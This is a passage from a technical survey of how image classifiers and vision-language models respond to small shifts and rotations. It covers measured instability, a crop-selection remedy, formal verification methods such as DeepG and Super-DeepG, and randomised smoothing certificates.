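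*Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data* (2026) splits the whole picture into waves instead of patches and uses the strength of each wave as a token. A cyclic shift changes only the phase of each wave, meaning where its peaks fall, so the tokens stay the same. The drawback is that the network doesn't receive the phases, which also record how the parts of a picture are arranged.

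### How the ranking depends on the test

In the *Alias-Free ViT* experiments, the plain transformer, ViT-Base, did worst under crop shifts of up to six pixels but beat the ordinary XCiT, Swin and CvT under small bilinear shifts. The alias-free version did best in both tests.

A possible explanation is that a six-pixel shift moves the picture by more than a third of a 16-pixel patch, while a shift of less than a pixel hardly changes a weighted sum over the whole patch. Networks that begin with small filters depend more on fine detail, and bilinear interpolation also blurs that detail. But ViT-Base has 86 million weights, about three to four times as many as the others, so its size may have helped too.

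In Hu and colleagues' results, the ranking also depends on whether consistency or accuracy is measured. The two convolutions gave the most consistent labels under shifts, but deformable convolution and halo attention were the most accurate on the shifted images. Halo attention's predictions changed more often than those of ordinary convolution, but its accuracy was higher to begin with.

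## Tests of large pretrained and vision-language models

Many image systems now reuse a large network trained on a huge collection of pictures. They use its features, the list of numbers it computes for each picture, for many different tasks. Shifman and Weiss found in 2024 that a one-pixel shift could still change the output of such networks, even though their training pictures show objects at many positions, which might have taught them to ignore small shifts.

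The tests covered two large pretrained networks. Open-CLIP learned to match pictures with captions from 2 billion pairs, and DINOv2, a vision transformer, learned from unlabelled pictures. For comparison, the tests also included several networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way and the alias-free convnet (AFC) of Michaeli and colleagues.

### Labels and nearest neighbours

Shifman and Weiss shifted the crop on 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose main object stays visible in every crop. They checked whether the shift changed the predicted label or the nearest neighbour, meaning the photograph with the most similar features among about 1,300 others of the same class. They counted any change, whether or not the original label was right.

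The table gives the percentage of photographs for which an attacker could change the output by choosing the worst shift within the limit.

| Network | Accuracy | Neighbour changed, 1 pixel | Neighbour changed, 9 pixels | Label changed, 1 pixel | Label changed, 9 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 54 | 90 | 14 | 30 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78 | 41 | 79 | 10 | 25 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83 | 34 | 71 | 6 | 14 |
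| Open-CLIP | 69 | 43 | 78 | 15 | 35 |
| DINOv2 | 84 | 38 | 73 | 7 | 16 |
| AFC | 75 | 10 | 45 | 3 | 12 |

The large ConvNeXt model, ConvNeXt-L, did about as well as DINOv2 despite training only on ImageNet. DINOv2, a vision transformer, may still have benefited from training on more data. A one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour of 38% of photographs with DINOv2, compared with 63% with an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet, but the two networks also differ in ways other than their training data.

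Open-CLIP's labels were the least stable, but this may be partly due to how Shifman and Weiss tested it. They measured its accuracy by comparing features with those of labelled pictures, whereas they used a trained final layer for most of the other networks.

A random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest neighbour 15% of the time and its predicted label 2.4% of the time. Dividing these rates by the worst-case rates suggests that a vulnerable photograph fails under roughly 40% of the possible one-pixel shifts, so an attacker doesn't have to search hard. In one example, DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" rose and fell sharply as the crop window slid sideways by a few pixels. Shifman and Weiss attribute similar oscillations in other photographs to the transformer's division of the image into separate patches.

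### Why the neighbour changes more often

The nearest-neighbour test is much stricter than the label test, because a small shift can change which photograph is nearest without changing the label. Suppose the two photographs closest to the test picture in feature space both show golf balls, at distances of 0.500 and 0.502. A shift that changes each distance by 0.002 can swap them, but the label stays the same if the nearest photograph of any other object is at 0.8.

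Many of the changes are harmless. For a photograph of a baby with a lens cap, the 1,024 crops retrieved four different neighbours, all similar to the original. The 38% figure shows that DINOv2's features change enough to reorder close candidates, not that 38% of users would get a wrong answer.

Shifman and Weiss chose the stricter test because developers use these features for many tasks besides predicting ImageNet labels. *What DINO saw* suggests that the changes matter when there is little or no labelled data, as in materials science, the paper's example. When developers train a final layer on enough labelled data, it can learn to ignore the parts of the features that depend on position.

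The AFC's output stays the same under a cyclic shift, but a one-pixel crop shift, which brings in new content at the edge, changed the neighbour for 10% of photographs and the label for 3%. The AFC was still the most stable network in the table, so removing aliasing helped with camera-like shifts that the AFC's guarantee doesn't cover.

### Selecting a crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that requires no retraining, called Robust Inference by Crop Selection. It works like this for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels:

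1. Take every possible crop of 140 × 140 pixels. There are 85 positions in each direction, so 7,225 crops.
2. Give each crop a score by multiplying its pixels by a fixed filter and adding up the products.
3. Discard crops at the edge of the range and crops that don't score higher than all eight of their neighbours. Choose the highest-scoring crop that remains.
4. Run the network on that crop alone.

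The score must always be the same for the same pixels, but it doesn't have to locate the object. After a small camera movement, most of the old crops still exist at slightly different positions. If the same crop is selected again, the network receives the same input, so its output can't change. One version of the score uses a filter of random numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the result by a fixed number. Another uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which contrasts the centre of a region with its surroundings.

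The method fails only if the winning crop is near the edge of the range. Let m be the number of crop positions in one direction and Δ the largest shift. The original and shifted pictures together contain m + 2Δ positions, of which the middle m − 2Δ appear in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to fall at any position, then

$$P(\text{attacker succeeds}) \le 1-\left(\frac{m-2\Delta}{m+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

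The square accounts for the two directions. With m = 85 and Δ = 1, the limit is 1 − (83/87)², or 9%. Real scores only approximately meet the condition of equal likelihood. The limit also applies to the average over many pictures, so it may not hold for a particular one.

The table compares this limit with the results for DINOv2 and the random filter. It gives the percentage of photographs for which an attacker could change the output.

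| Largest shift | Theoretical limit | Neighbour, DINOv2 alone | Neighbour, crop selection | Label, DINOv2 alone | Label, crop selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 pixel | 9 | 38 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 pixels | 25 | 59 | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 pixels | 38 | 67 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| 9 pixels | 58 | 73 | 39 | 16 | 10 |

The measured results are better than the limit because the network often gives the same output even when the method selects a different crop. The guarantee is of little use for labels, since DINOv2 without the method does better than the limit at every shift size. The method still considerably reduced the actual number of label changes.

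The selected crop contains only 39% of the picture's area, and the drop in accuracy depends on the network. With the random filter, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, but ConvNeXt-L's fell from 83.5% to 78.1% and ConvNeXt-T's from 78.3% to 73.3%. Shifman and Weiss call the decrease negligible, which is fair for DINOv2 but not for the two ConvNeXt networks.

A larger crop would preserve more accuracy but weaken the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method chooses a 224-pixel crop, the usual size for ImageNet, from a 256-pixel picture. However, this leaves only 33 positions in each direction, which raises the limit for a one-pixel shift to 22%.

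With the small ConvNeXt that the AFC is based on, crop selection was more stable than the AFC against one-pixel shifts but less stable against nine-pixel shifts. An attacker with a one-pixel shift could change the label for 2% of photographs with crop selection and 3% with the AFC. At nine pixels, the figures were 17% with crop selection and 12% with the AFC.

The method can also guarantee invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts if it includes crops that wrap around the image's edges. A cyclic shift then leaves the set of crops unchanged, so the method always selects the same crop, barring ties. With this version of the method, DINOv2 was 83.9% accurate on ImageNet. Neither version guarantees invariance to fractional shifts or rotations.

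### Answers to questions about pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text, such as a question, and writes an answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested whether small changes to the picture alter that answer. They used eight horizontal cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, and rotations of 30° in either direction. They enlarged the frame of each rotated picture so no content was lost.

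Rosenfeld and colleagues compared models on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two photographs that require different answers, so a model can't succeed by ignoring the picture. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 images, and several smaller open models on the whole benchmark. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Answers changed by a shift | Images affected by at least one shift | Answers changed by a rotation | Images affected by at least one rotation |
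| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 | 14 | 30 |
| InternVL | 5 | 14 | 12 | 21 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 | 7 | 14 |

The failures cluster here too. On average, GPT-4o's answer about an affected image changes under about three of the eight shifts.

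On another benchmark, SEEDBench, shifts affected 31% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to questions about counting objects or reading text, but only 14% of its answers about the overall scene. Counting and reading probably depend more on fine detail.

Models change their answers mostly when their confidence is low. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' data, a model's confidence and the stability of its answer under visual changes had a correlation of 0.76. But confident answers can change too. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but after a cyclic shift of two pixels it answered that the picture did not, and its probabilities changed greatly.

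Stability is therefore useful for spotting mistakes. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini's answers were right, using only the stability of the open models' answers under all the changes they tried. It identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it picked were right. Using Gemini's own confidence identified only 21% at the same precision.

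In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied the same shifts and rotations to a newer open model, Qwen3-VL-2B. They gave it multiple-choice questions from SEEDBench and took the option with the highest probability as its answer. Shifts changed 6.2% of answers and affected 16.8% of images, close to the rates for GPT-4o and Gemini. Rotations changed 12.2% of answers and affected 16.6% of images.

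Average accuracy does not reflect most of these changes. Of about 28,000 shifted versions, 694 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 618 did the reverse, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

On average, shifts also moved the model's internal features by only about 4% of the typical distance between the features of two unrelated pictures, and rotations moved them by about 9%.

### Whether larger models do better

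Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones. Their clearest comparison for shifts and rotations is between two sizes of Google's open Gemma-3 model on SEEDBench. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed by a shift | Images affected by a shift | Answers changed by a rotation | Images affected by a rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
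| Gemma-3, 4 billion weights | 47 | 9.7 | 22.9 | 17.3 | 23.4 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion weights | 53 | 14.5 | 35.5 | 25.9 | 34.1 |

Wani and colleagues' counts of right and wrong answers imply an accuracy of 23% for the smaller model, about what guessing among four options would achieve. On a second benchmark, MMMU, their counts imply 25% for both models. The rates of changed answers don't depend on which answer is right, but a model that is close to guessing would probably change its answers easily. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how size affects a model that understands the questions.

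In other comparisons, the larger model was more stable. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, shifts affected 24% of images for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL and 17% for the larger one, and rotations affected 30% and 17%, respectively. The large ConvNeXt was also more stable than the small one in Shifman and Weiss's experiment. So larger models aren't reliably more stable, but there's no good evidence that they're less stable either.

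### Seams and questions about direction

A cyclic shift leaves a visible seam and can cut an object near the edge in two, which could change the correct answer to a counting question.

Seams probably don't explain most of the failures. Rosenfeld and colleagues also added a black border of up to 16 pixels around each picture or cropped the same amount from every side. Neither change creates a seam, yet together they affected 18% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini, almost the same as the shifts. But borders and crops change the picture's size, so they aren't a perfect control.

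Rotation can also change the correct answer, for example when the question is whether a squirrel is climbing up. To account for this, Rosenfeld and colleagues used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to separate the questions that depend on orientation from those that don't. They then rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30°. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, but many of the other answers changed too.

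Wani and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-2B with changes that don't move anything in the picture. On 100 images from a different dataset, JPEG compression changed 7.4% of the model's answers and blurring changed 8.0%. These rates are similar to the 6.2% for shifts, which suggests that the model is sensitive to many small changes, not just shifts.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the rates above may not apply to current systems. Some later models have been tested on related abilities instead. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested whether models could recognise one picture as a rotated copy of another. For photographs rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 85%. For handwritten characters from 50 scripts, rotated by 10° to 90°, the figures were 70% and 55%.

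These models have trouble recognising a rotation when the picture contains no familiar object. Recognising a rotation is a different skill from giving the same answer before and after it. A model may name a tilted dog correctly but be unable to tell how far the image has been rotated. In *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025), for instance, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably distinguish a 90° rotation from a 270° one.

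*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on medical scans. Reversing the order of the images changed GPT-5.4's answer about which side a lesion was on in 22% of cases for one type of scan and 28% for another. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 10% and 14%. The images themselves stayed the same, so this result concerns how the models combine several images, not how they respond to shifts.

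### Medical classifiers and a commercial service

In the most detailed medical test, *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained CNNs to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The networks did about as well as dermatologists on standard measures. The researchers then rotated and mirrored the test images and changed their brightness and contrast. At the threshold that matched the dermatologists' sensitivity, at least one of these changes flipped the classification of 16 of 101 lesions in one dataset. Across all their datasets, the share ranged from 6.5% to 22%.

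The networks failed in these ways even though their training included random rotations. Averaging predictions over several altered copies of each picture also did not improve their ability to distinguish melanomas from moles.

Ordinary differences between photographs caused even more problems. The same dataset had several pictures of each of 79 lesions, taken from different angles or distances during one clinic visit, and the network gave conflicting verdicts on 24 of these lesions. These were research networks, not commercial products, but Young and colleagues note that clinics could already use approved AI tools for which nobody had reported such tests.

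The type of network may affect robustness to shifts more on medical images than on everyday photographs. *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* found that CNNs and vision transformers varied by similar amounts on shifted ImageNet images but by clearly different amounts on shifted medical images, where CNNs did better.

In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial service that gives each picture several labels, each with a confidence score. They rotated 100 street photographs through a full circle in steps of 3°. The service returned fewer high-confidence labels even at small angles, and lost most of them at large angles. Their score gives no credit for related labels, so a change from "landmark" to "architecture" counts as an error even though both may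 be right.

They also trained a ResNet-50 to estimate the angle and turned each picture upright before sending it to the service. This restored most of the original labels. The network sometimes left a picture upside down, so they ran each corrected picture through it a second time. The result dates from 2019 and does not show how the service performs now.

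## Formal verification: proving that no rotation or shift in a range changes the label

When a grid search finds no harmful rotation, the network may still fail at an angle between two grid points. Formal verification tries to rule this out with a mathematical proof. For a picture x with the correct label y and a set S of allowed transformations, a program called a verifier has to show that

$$\min_{T\in S}\Big[f_y(T(x))-\max_{k\neq y} f_k(T(x))\Big] > 0$$

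where f with the index k is the network's score for label k. The expression in brackets is the margin. An attack measures the margin at particular transformations, so the lowest value it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum. A verifier calculates a number that the minimum can't fall below. If that number is positive, no attacker restricted to S can change the label, however long the attacker searches.

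Each proof covers one image, one network and one way of interpolating pixels and filling the edges. Researchers therefore attempt a separate proof for each image in a test set, often 100 images, and report the share for which the proof succeeds.

### Checking every whole-pixel shift

Whole-pixel shifts can be verified by testing every one. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 pictures, and if the network labels all 49 correctly, no whole-pixel shift in that range changes the label. The *Alias-Free ViT* experiments tested 169 whole-pixel shifts, so their worst-case accuracies are exact for shifts of up to six pixels. At the 1.4 milliseconds per picture that Michaeli and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt, testing all 50,176 cyclic shifts of a 224-by-224-pixel picture would take about 70 seconds.

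Pei, Cao and colleagues could check every rotation only because they filled each pixel of the rotated image by copying the nearest pixel of the original, which produces a finite number of distinct images. With bilinear interpolation, even a 1° range of rotations produces infinitely many distinct images, and so does a range of fractional shifts.

### Bounds on a single pixel

Verifiers enclose all the pictures that the allowed rotations and shifts can produce in a larger set that is easier to calculate with. Building this set requires limits on the value of each pixel.

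As the rotation angle grows, a pixel's value changes smoothly except at kinks where the sampling point crosses a grid line. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) tracks one pixel of an MNIST digit through a rotation from 0 to 45° (about 0.79 radians). The table gives the pixel's value at five sampled angles φ, along with two lines explained below.

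| Angle φ in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Lowered line, 0.97 − 0.90φ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The simplest limits are a fixed minimum and maximum, which here must be at most 0.44 and at least 0.98. These limits allow a value of 0.44 at 0.1 radians, where the pixel is really 0.98. A sloping line follows the curve more closely.

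Intervals also lose the relationship between pixel values. Suppose a white dot on black slides to the right by t pixels, with t between 0 and 1. The pixel it leaves has the value 1 − t and the pixel it enters has the value t, so their sum is always 1. With intervals, each pixel can be anything from 0 to 1, so the sum can be anything from 0 to 2, and the enclosing set includes pictures with no dot and pictures with two. Linear bounds in t keep the sum at exactly 1.

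### How DeepG builds its bounds

Balunović and colleagues' program, DeepG, fits linear bounds to the whole transformation at once. Earlier methods bounded each arithmetic step separately, which added some slack every time. DeepG works as follows:

1. Split the range of angles into smaller pieces and treat each piece separately.
2. Sample some angles from the piece and transform the picture at each one.
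3. For each pixel, find the line that stays at or below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap.
4. Calculate how far the true curve could fall below this line at angles that were not sampled, and lower the line by that amount.
5. Build a line above the curve in the same way, and pass both lines to a verifier for the network.

In the example, the fitted line touches the curve at the first and last samples. DeepG calculates that the curve falls at most 0.10 below the line anywhere in the range, so it lowers the line by 0.10.

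That calculation uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the gap between the curve and the line never changes faster than L per radian. If the gap is r in the middle of a stretch of width h, then everywhere in the stretch

$$\text{gap}(\varphi)\ \ge\ r-\frac{L\,h}{2}$$

For example, with r = 0.03, L = 2 and h = 0.1, the curve can fall at most 0.07 below the line. Halving the stretch halves the allowance Lh/2 from 0.1 to 0.05. DeepG keeps dividing the stretch where the gap could be lowest until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. L only has to be an upper limit, so DeepG can compute it by applying interval arithmetic to the formula for the slope.

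This argument holds despite the kinks at whole-pixel positions that Bounja and Sakat analysed, as long as L bounds the slopes on both sides of each kink. Their approximation describes the kinks closely, but it doesn't certify the label for rotations of a given size.

### From pixels to labels

The verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. Suppose the bounds are intervals, and a filter subtracts a pixel between 0.1 and 0.3 from one between 0.2 and 0.5. The result lies between −0.1 and 0.4, and a ReLU narrows this to between 0 and 0.4. Finally, the verifier checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. DeepG uses the DeepPoly verifier, whose linear bounds are tighter than intervals but still loosen at nonlinear functions.

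Balunović and colleagues tested an MNIST network with 9,618 neurons and CIFAR-10 networks with 45,216. They trained the networks on randomly transformed pictures with worst-case pixel noise added. The attack tried 100 random transformations per picture. Percentages in the table are out of the pictures that the network classified correctly when unaltered.

| Pictures and range | Attack succeeded | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
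| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with 2% shear | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

The network in the third row classified only 71% of unaltered pictures correctly, so its certified accuracy was about 63%. For a larger residual network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG proved for 91% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures that no rotation of up to 2° changes the label. This took almost nine minutes per picture.

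### Tighter bounds and faster calculation

A single line fits badly where the pixel's value rises and then falls. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses two lines below the value and two above it. At any angle, the lower bound is the higher of the two lower lines, and the upper bound is the lower of the two upper lines.

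They also replaced DeepPoly with Venus, a slower verifier that can treat each ReLU as either on or off and work through the combinations. Most of the improvement came from this change. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, Venus raised the proved share from 88% to 91% with single lines, and adding the second line raised it to 93%. For CIFAR-10 rotations with shear, the same two changes raised the share from 54% to 65% and then to 66%.

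Using two lines instead of one for each bound on a pixel's value helps more when the range of rotations or shifts isn't split into smaller ranges. On a small convolutional MNIST network with rotations of up to 10°, Batten and colleagues proved that the label stays the same for 20% of 50 digits with one line and 48% with two. For small shifts, the share rose from 0% to 32%.

Cutting the range into finer pieces was even more effective once the calculation was fast enough. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduced Super-DeepG, a version of DeepG rewritten to run on a GPU. The best line must touch at least one of the sampled values, so Super-DeepG directly calculates the best slope through each sample and keeps the best line, for all pixels at once. It also replaces DeepG's repeated splitting with a fixed number of equal stretches, which it checks in one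 pass.

The table compares the two programs with the same settings. Certified accuracy here is a percentage of all pictures, and the times are per picture.

| Pictures and range | Unaltered accuracy | Certified accuracy | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98 | 98 | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 99 | 98 | 461 s | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74 | 65 | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

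Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG can't use a GPU and Cohen and colleagues ran it on an older processor than its creators had used. But the shorter times make it practical to split the range into smaller pieces. With pieces of 6°, Super-DeepG proved that the label stays the same for 86% of the MNIST digits, fewer than the 91% for Batten and colleagues' method. With pieces of 1°, it proved this for 98%, which is every digit the network had classified correctly.

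Super-DeepG also worked on a Tiny ImageNet network that was 59% accurate and had no special training for geometric robustness. It proved for 18% of the pictures that no rotation of up to 5° changes the label. This required splitting the range into 500 pieces and took 3.7 seconds per picture.

Splitting takes much more computation when rotation and shifts are combined. Covering the full range of Engstrom and colleagues' grid, with 30° of rotation and three pixels of shift each way, would take 60 × 30 × 30 = 54,000 pieces of 1° by 0.2 pixels by 0.2 pixels. Checking them at the speed of the MNIST shift test would take about 12 minutes per digit, and combined pieces would probably take longer. Balunović, Batten, Cohen and their colleagues report no proof for that combined range.

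### "Not verified" and "not robust"

A proof can fail because some rotation or shift in the range changes the label, because the bounds are too loose, or because the verifier runs out of time. Only the first means that the network isn't robust.

In the MNIST shift test of Balunović and colleagues, the attack found a shift that changed the label for 1% of the digits, and DeepG proved that no shift in the range could do so for 77%. The other 22% are undecided. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, the attack and DeepG together settled nearly 99% of the cases, so almost all of the images DeepG could not verify do have a rotation in that range that changes the label.

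A counterexample from a verifier may not be a real failure. Batten and colleagues tested a small two-layer network on sheared digits. With single lines, Venus proved that the label held for 20% of the digits and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two lines, it proved 26% and reported counterexamples for 74%. If both tests used the same 50 digits, three of the single-line counterexamples must have been pictures that lie inside the enclosing set but that no shear in the range can produce. Batten and colleagues call the counterexamples valid, but checking each one would require running the network on an actual sheared picture.

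Time limits also leave many cases undecided. In the 10° rotation test, Venus used two lines to prove 48% of the digits robust and found no counterexamples. It could not decide the other 52% within the limit of 30 minutes per digit.

### Camera motion

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, May 2026) extended Batten and colleagues' method to a moving camera. When a camera views a flat surface such as a traffic sign, a change in the camera's position or direction moves each pixel according to a fixed formula, so the same kind of bounds applies. Rolling the camera about its viewing direction is equivalent to rotating the picture. Turning the camera sideways (yaw) or up and down (pitch) also changes the perspective.

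The experiments tested networks from a verification competition on 100 images from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Venus proved that no rotation between 0 and 5° changes the label.

| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roll (rotation of the picture) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 25 | 7 | 0 |

Pitch and yaw are harder partly because they also shift the picture. With the camera settings Durand and colleagues describe, a 5° yaw would move the centre by roughly an eighth of the picture's width, more than the largest shift in Engstrom and colleagues' grid. On MNIST, the share of images proved robust fell from 76% for yaws up to 1° to none for yaws up to 10°. Larger ranges give the network more chances to fail, but they also make the bounds looser, so the drop doesn't measure robustness alone.

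The zeros for traffic signs are ambiguous in the same way. Checking a sign took about 89 minutes on average, and 178 runs timed out across six kinds of movement, three of which change the camera's position. If each kind was tested on all 100 signs, about 70% of the runs finished in time but produced no proof. Durand and colleagues note that earlier work had found such networks fragile even under pixel noise. Filling the edges with reflections instead of black didn't change the result, so black borders are probably not the cause.

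They also tested a classifier that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible. Venus proved that the label would not change for 16% of the test pictures under camera movements of 10 centimetres, but for only 1% under rotations of 1°. The classifier had not been trained for robustness.

### Search with estimated bounds on large networks

All these networks are small compared with the usual ImageNet classifiers. To reach larger ones, researchers either accept statistical guarantees or treat the network as a black box, as Wang and colleagues do with GeoRobust. They prove that rotating, shifting and rescaling a picture with bilinear interpolation is a Lipschitz-continuous operation. If the network is Lipschitz-continuous as well, there is a constant K that limits how fast the margin can change. With n parameters, each rescaled to a range of length 1, they show that after T rounds

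$$\text{lowest margin found}-\text{true minimum}\ <\ \frac{K}{(T+1)^{1/n}}$$

The search eventually gets arbitrarily close to the worst transformation, but this may take a very long time. With three parameters, 999 rounds guarantee an error below K/10, but guaranteeing an error below K/100 takes almost a million.

The formula gives a proof only if K is known. Calculating the smallest valid K for a network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. GeoRobust instead uses the steepest slope measured between tested points. A narrow dip between those points could be steeper, so the resulting lower bound on the margin is an estimate. Wang and colleagues still call images "verified" if they pass.

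The table gives their results, in percent, for ImageNet networks under combined rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%.

| Network | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under attack | "Verified" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 54.0 | 31.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 |
| Swin | 80.2 | 34.6 | 13.2 |
| BEiT, large | 85.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 |

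ResNet-50's true worst-case accuracy is at most 54%, since GeoRobust found actual failures for the other 46% of pictures. It is at least 31% if the estimated slopes are high enough, which is not certain. In a simpler test on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 30°, GeoRobust "verified" 66.4% of the pictures, exactly the share that survived a fine grid search. This suggests that the estimates work well for a single parameter, but the grid could have missed failures too.

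GeoRobust's advantage is speed. It took about four seconds per picture for a ResNet-50 with three parameters.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks that resist attacks about equally well can differ greatly in how many images a verifier can prove will keep their label. Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tested each version with shifts of up to two pixels. The table gives the results as percentages.

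| Training | Unaltered accuracy | Attack succeeded | Proved with DeepG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| Random shifts | 99.0 | 4.0 | 46.5 |
| Pixel noise | 98.9 | 45.5 | 20.2 |
| Pixel noise and random shifts | 99.1 | 1.0 | 77.0 |

Adding pixel noise to the random shifts used in training lowered the attack's success rate by only three points but raised the share of images proved robust by 30 points. The noise helps verification because the enclosing set contains many slightly altered pictures as well as the real shifted ones, and a proof succeeds only if the network classifies all of them correctly.

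Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, put the verifier itself into the training. At each step they draw a random transformation θ, such as an angle, and minimise

$$\kappa\,L\big(f(T_\theta(x)),y\big)+(1-\kappa)\,L\big(\hat f(T_{[\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu]}(x)),y\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the transformed picture. In the second term, f̂ contains the worst scores that the interval bounds allow for any transformation within ν of θ, which are the lowest for the correct label and the highest for the others. The weight κ balances accuracy against provability.

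This requires a very fast verifier. The positions and weights used in interpolation depend on the transformation but not on the picture, so their verifier calculates them once and reuses them for every picture. It is 60 to 42,600 times as fast as the earlier method they compare it with, but the intervals it computes are loose.

Cohen and colleagues' tests show how much verification depends on the special training. In the table, "fast verifier" refers to Yang, Laurel and colleagues' program, and the figures are percentages of all pictures.

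| Pictures and range | Network | Unaltered accuracy | Fast verifier | Super-DeepG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | Trained with the verifier | 80.5 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| | Trained without it | 74.0 | 23.0 | 65.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | Trained with the verifier | 26.0 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| | Trained without it | 59.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

With the tighter bounds of Super-DeepG, the specially trained networks have no clear advantage in certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the specially trained network is less than half as accurate on unaltered pictures as the other network. The comparison is rough, because the tests used 10,000 pictures for the specially trained networks and only 100 for the others, and the Tiny ImageNet networks may differ in more than their training. Special training makes some proofs very fast. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, the fast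 verifier certified 94% of the digits in 0.002 seconds each, while Super-DeepG needed 0.17 seconds per digit on the same network.

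## Statistical certificates from randomised smoothing

Deterministic verifiers carry bounds through every layer, which restricts them to fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box and certifies a vote over its outputs. It randomly transforms the image many times, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Engstrom and colleagues used a similar vote but had no guarantee. If the random transformations follow a normal distribution and one label wins by enough, a theorem gives a range within which no further shift can change the winner, though rotations need extra work.

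### From vote shares to a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight version of the theorem for pixel noise. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to the parameters of a transformation. For a network f and a transformation T with parameter β, the smoothed classifier is

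$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr_{\beta\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2)}\big[f(T_\beta(x))=c\big]$$

where s is the width (standard deviation) of the normal distribution. The label g(x) stays the same under every further transformation of size up to

$$r=\frac{s}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here pA is a lower bound on the share of random copies that get the winning label, and pB is an upper bound on the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33.

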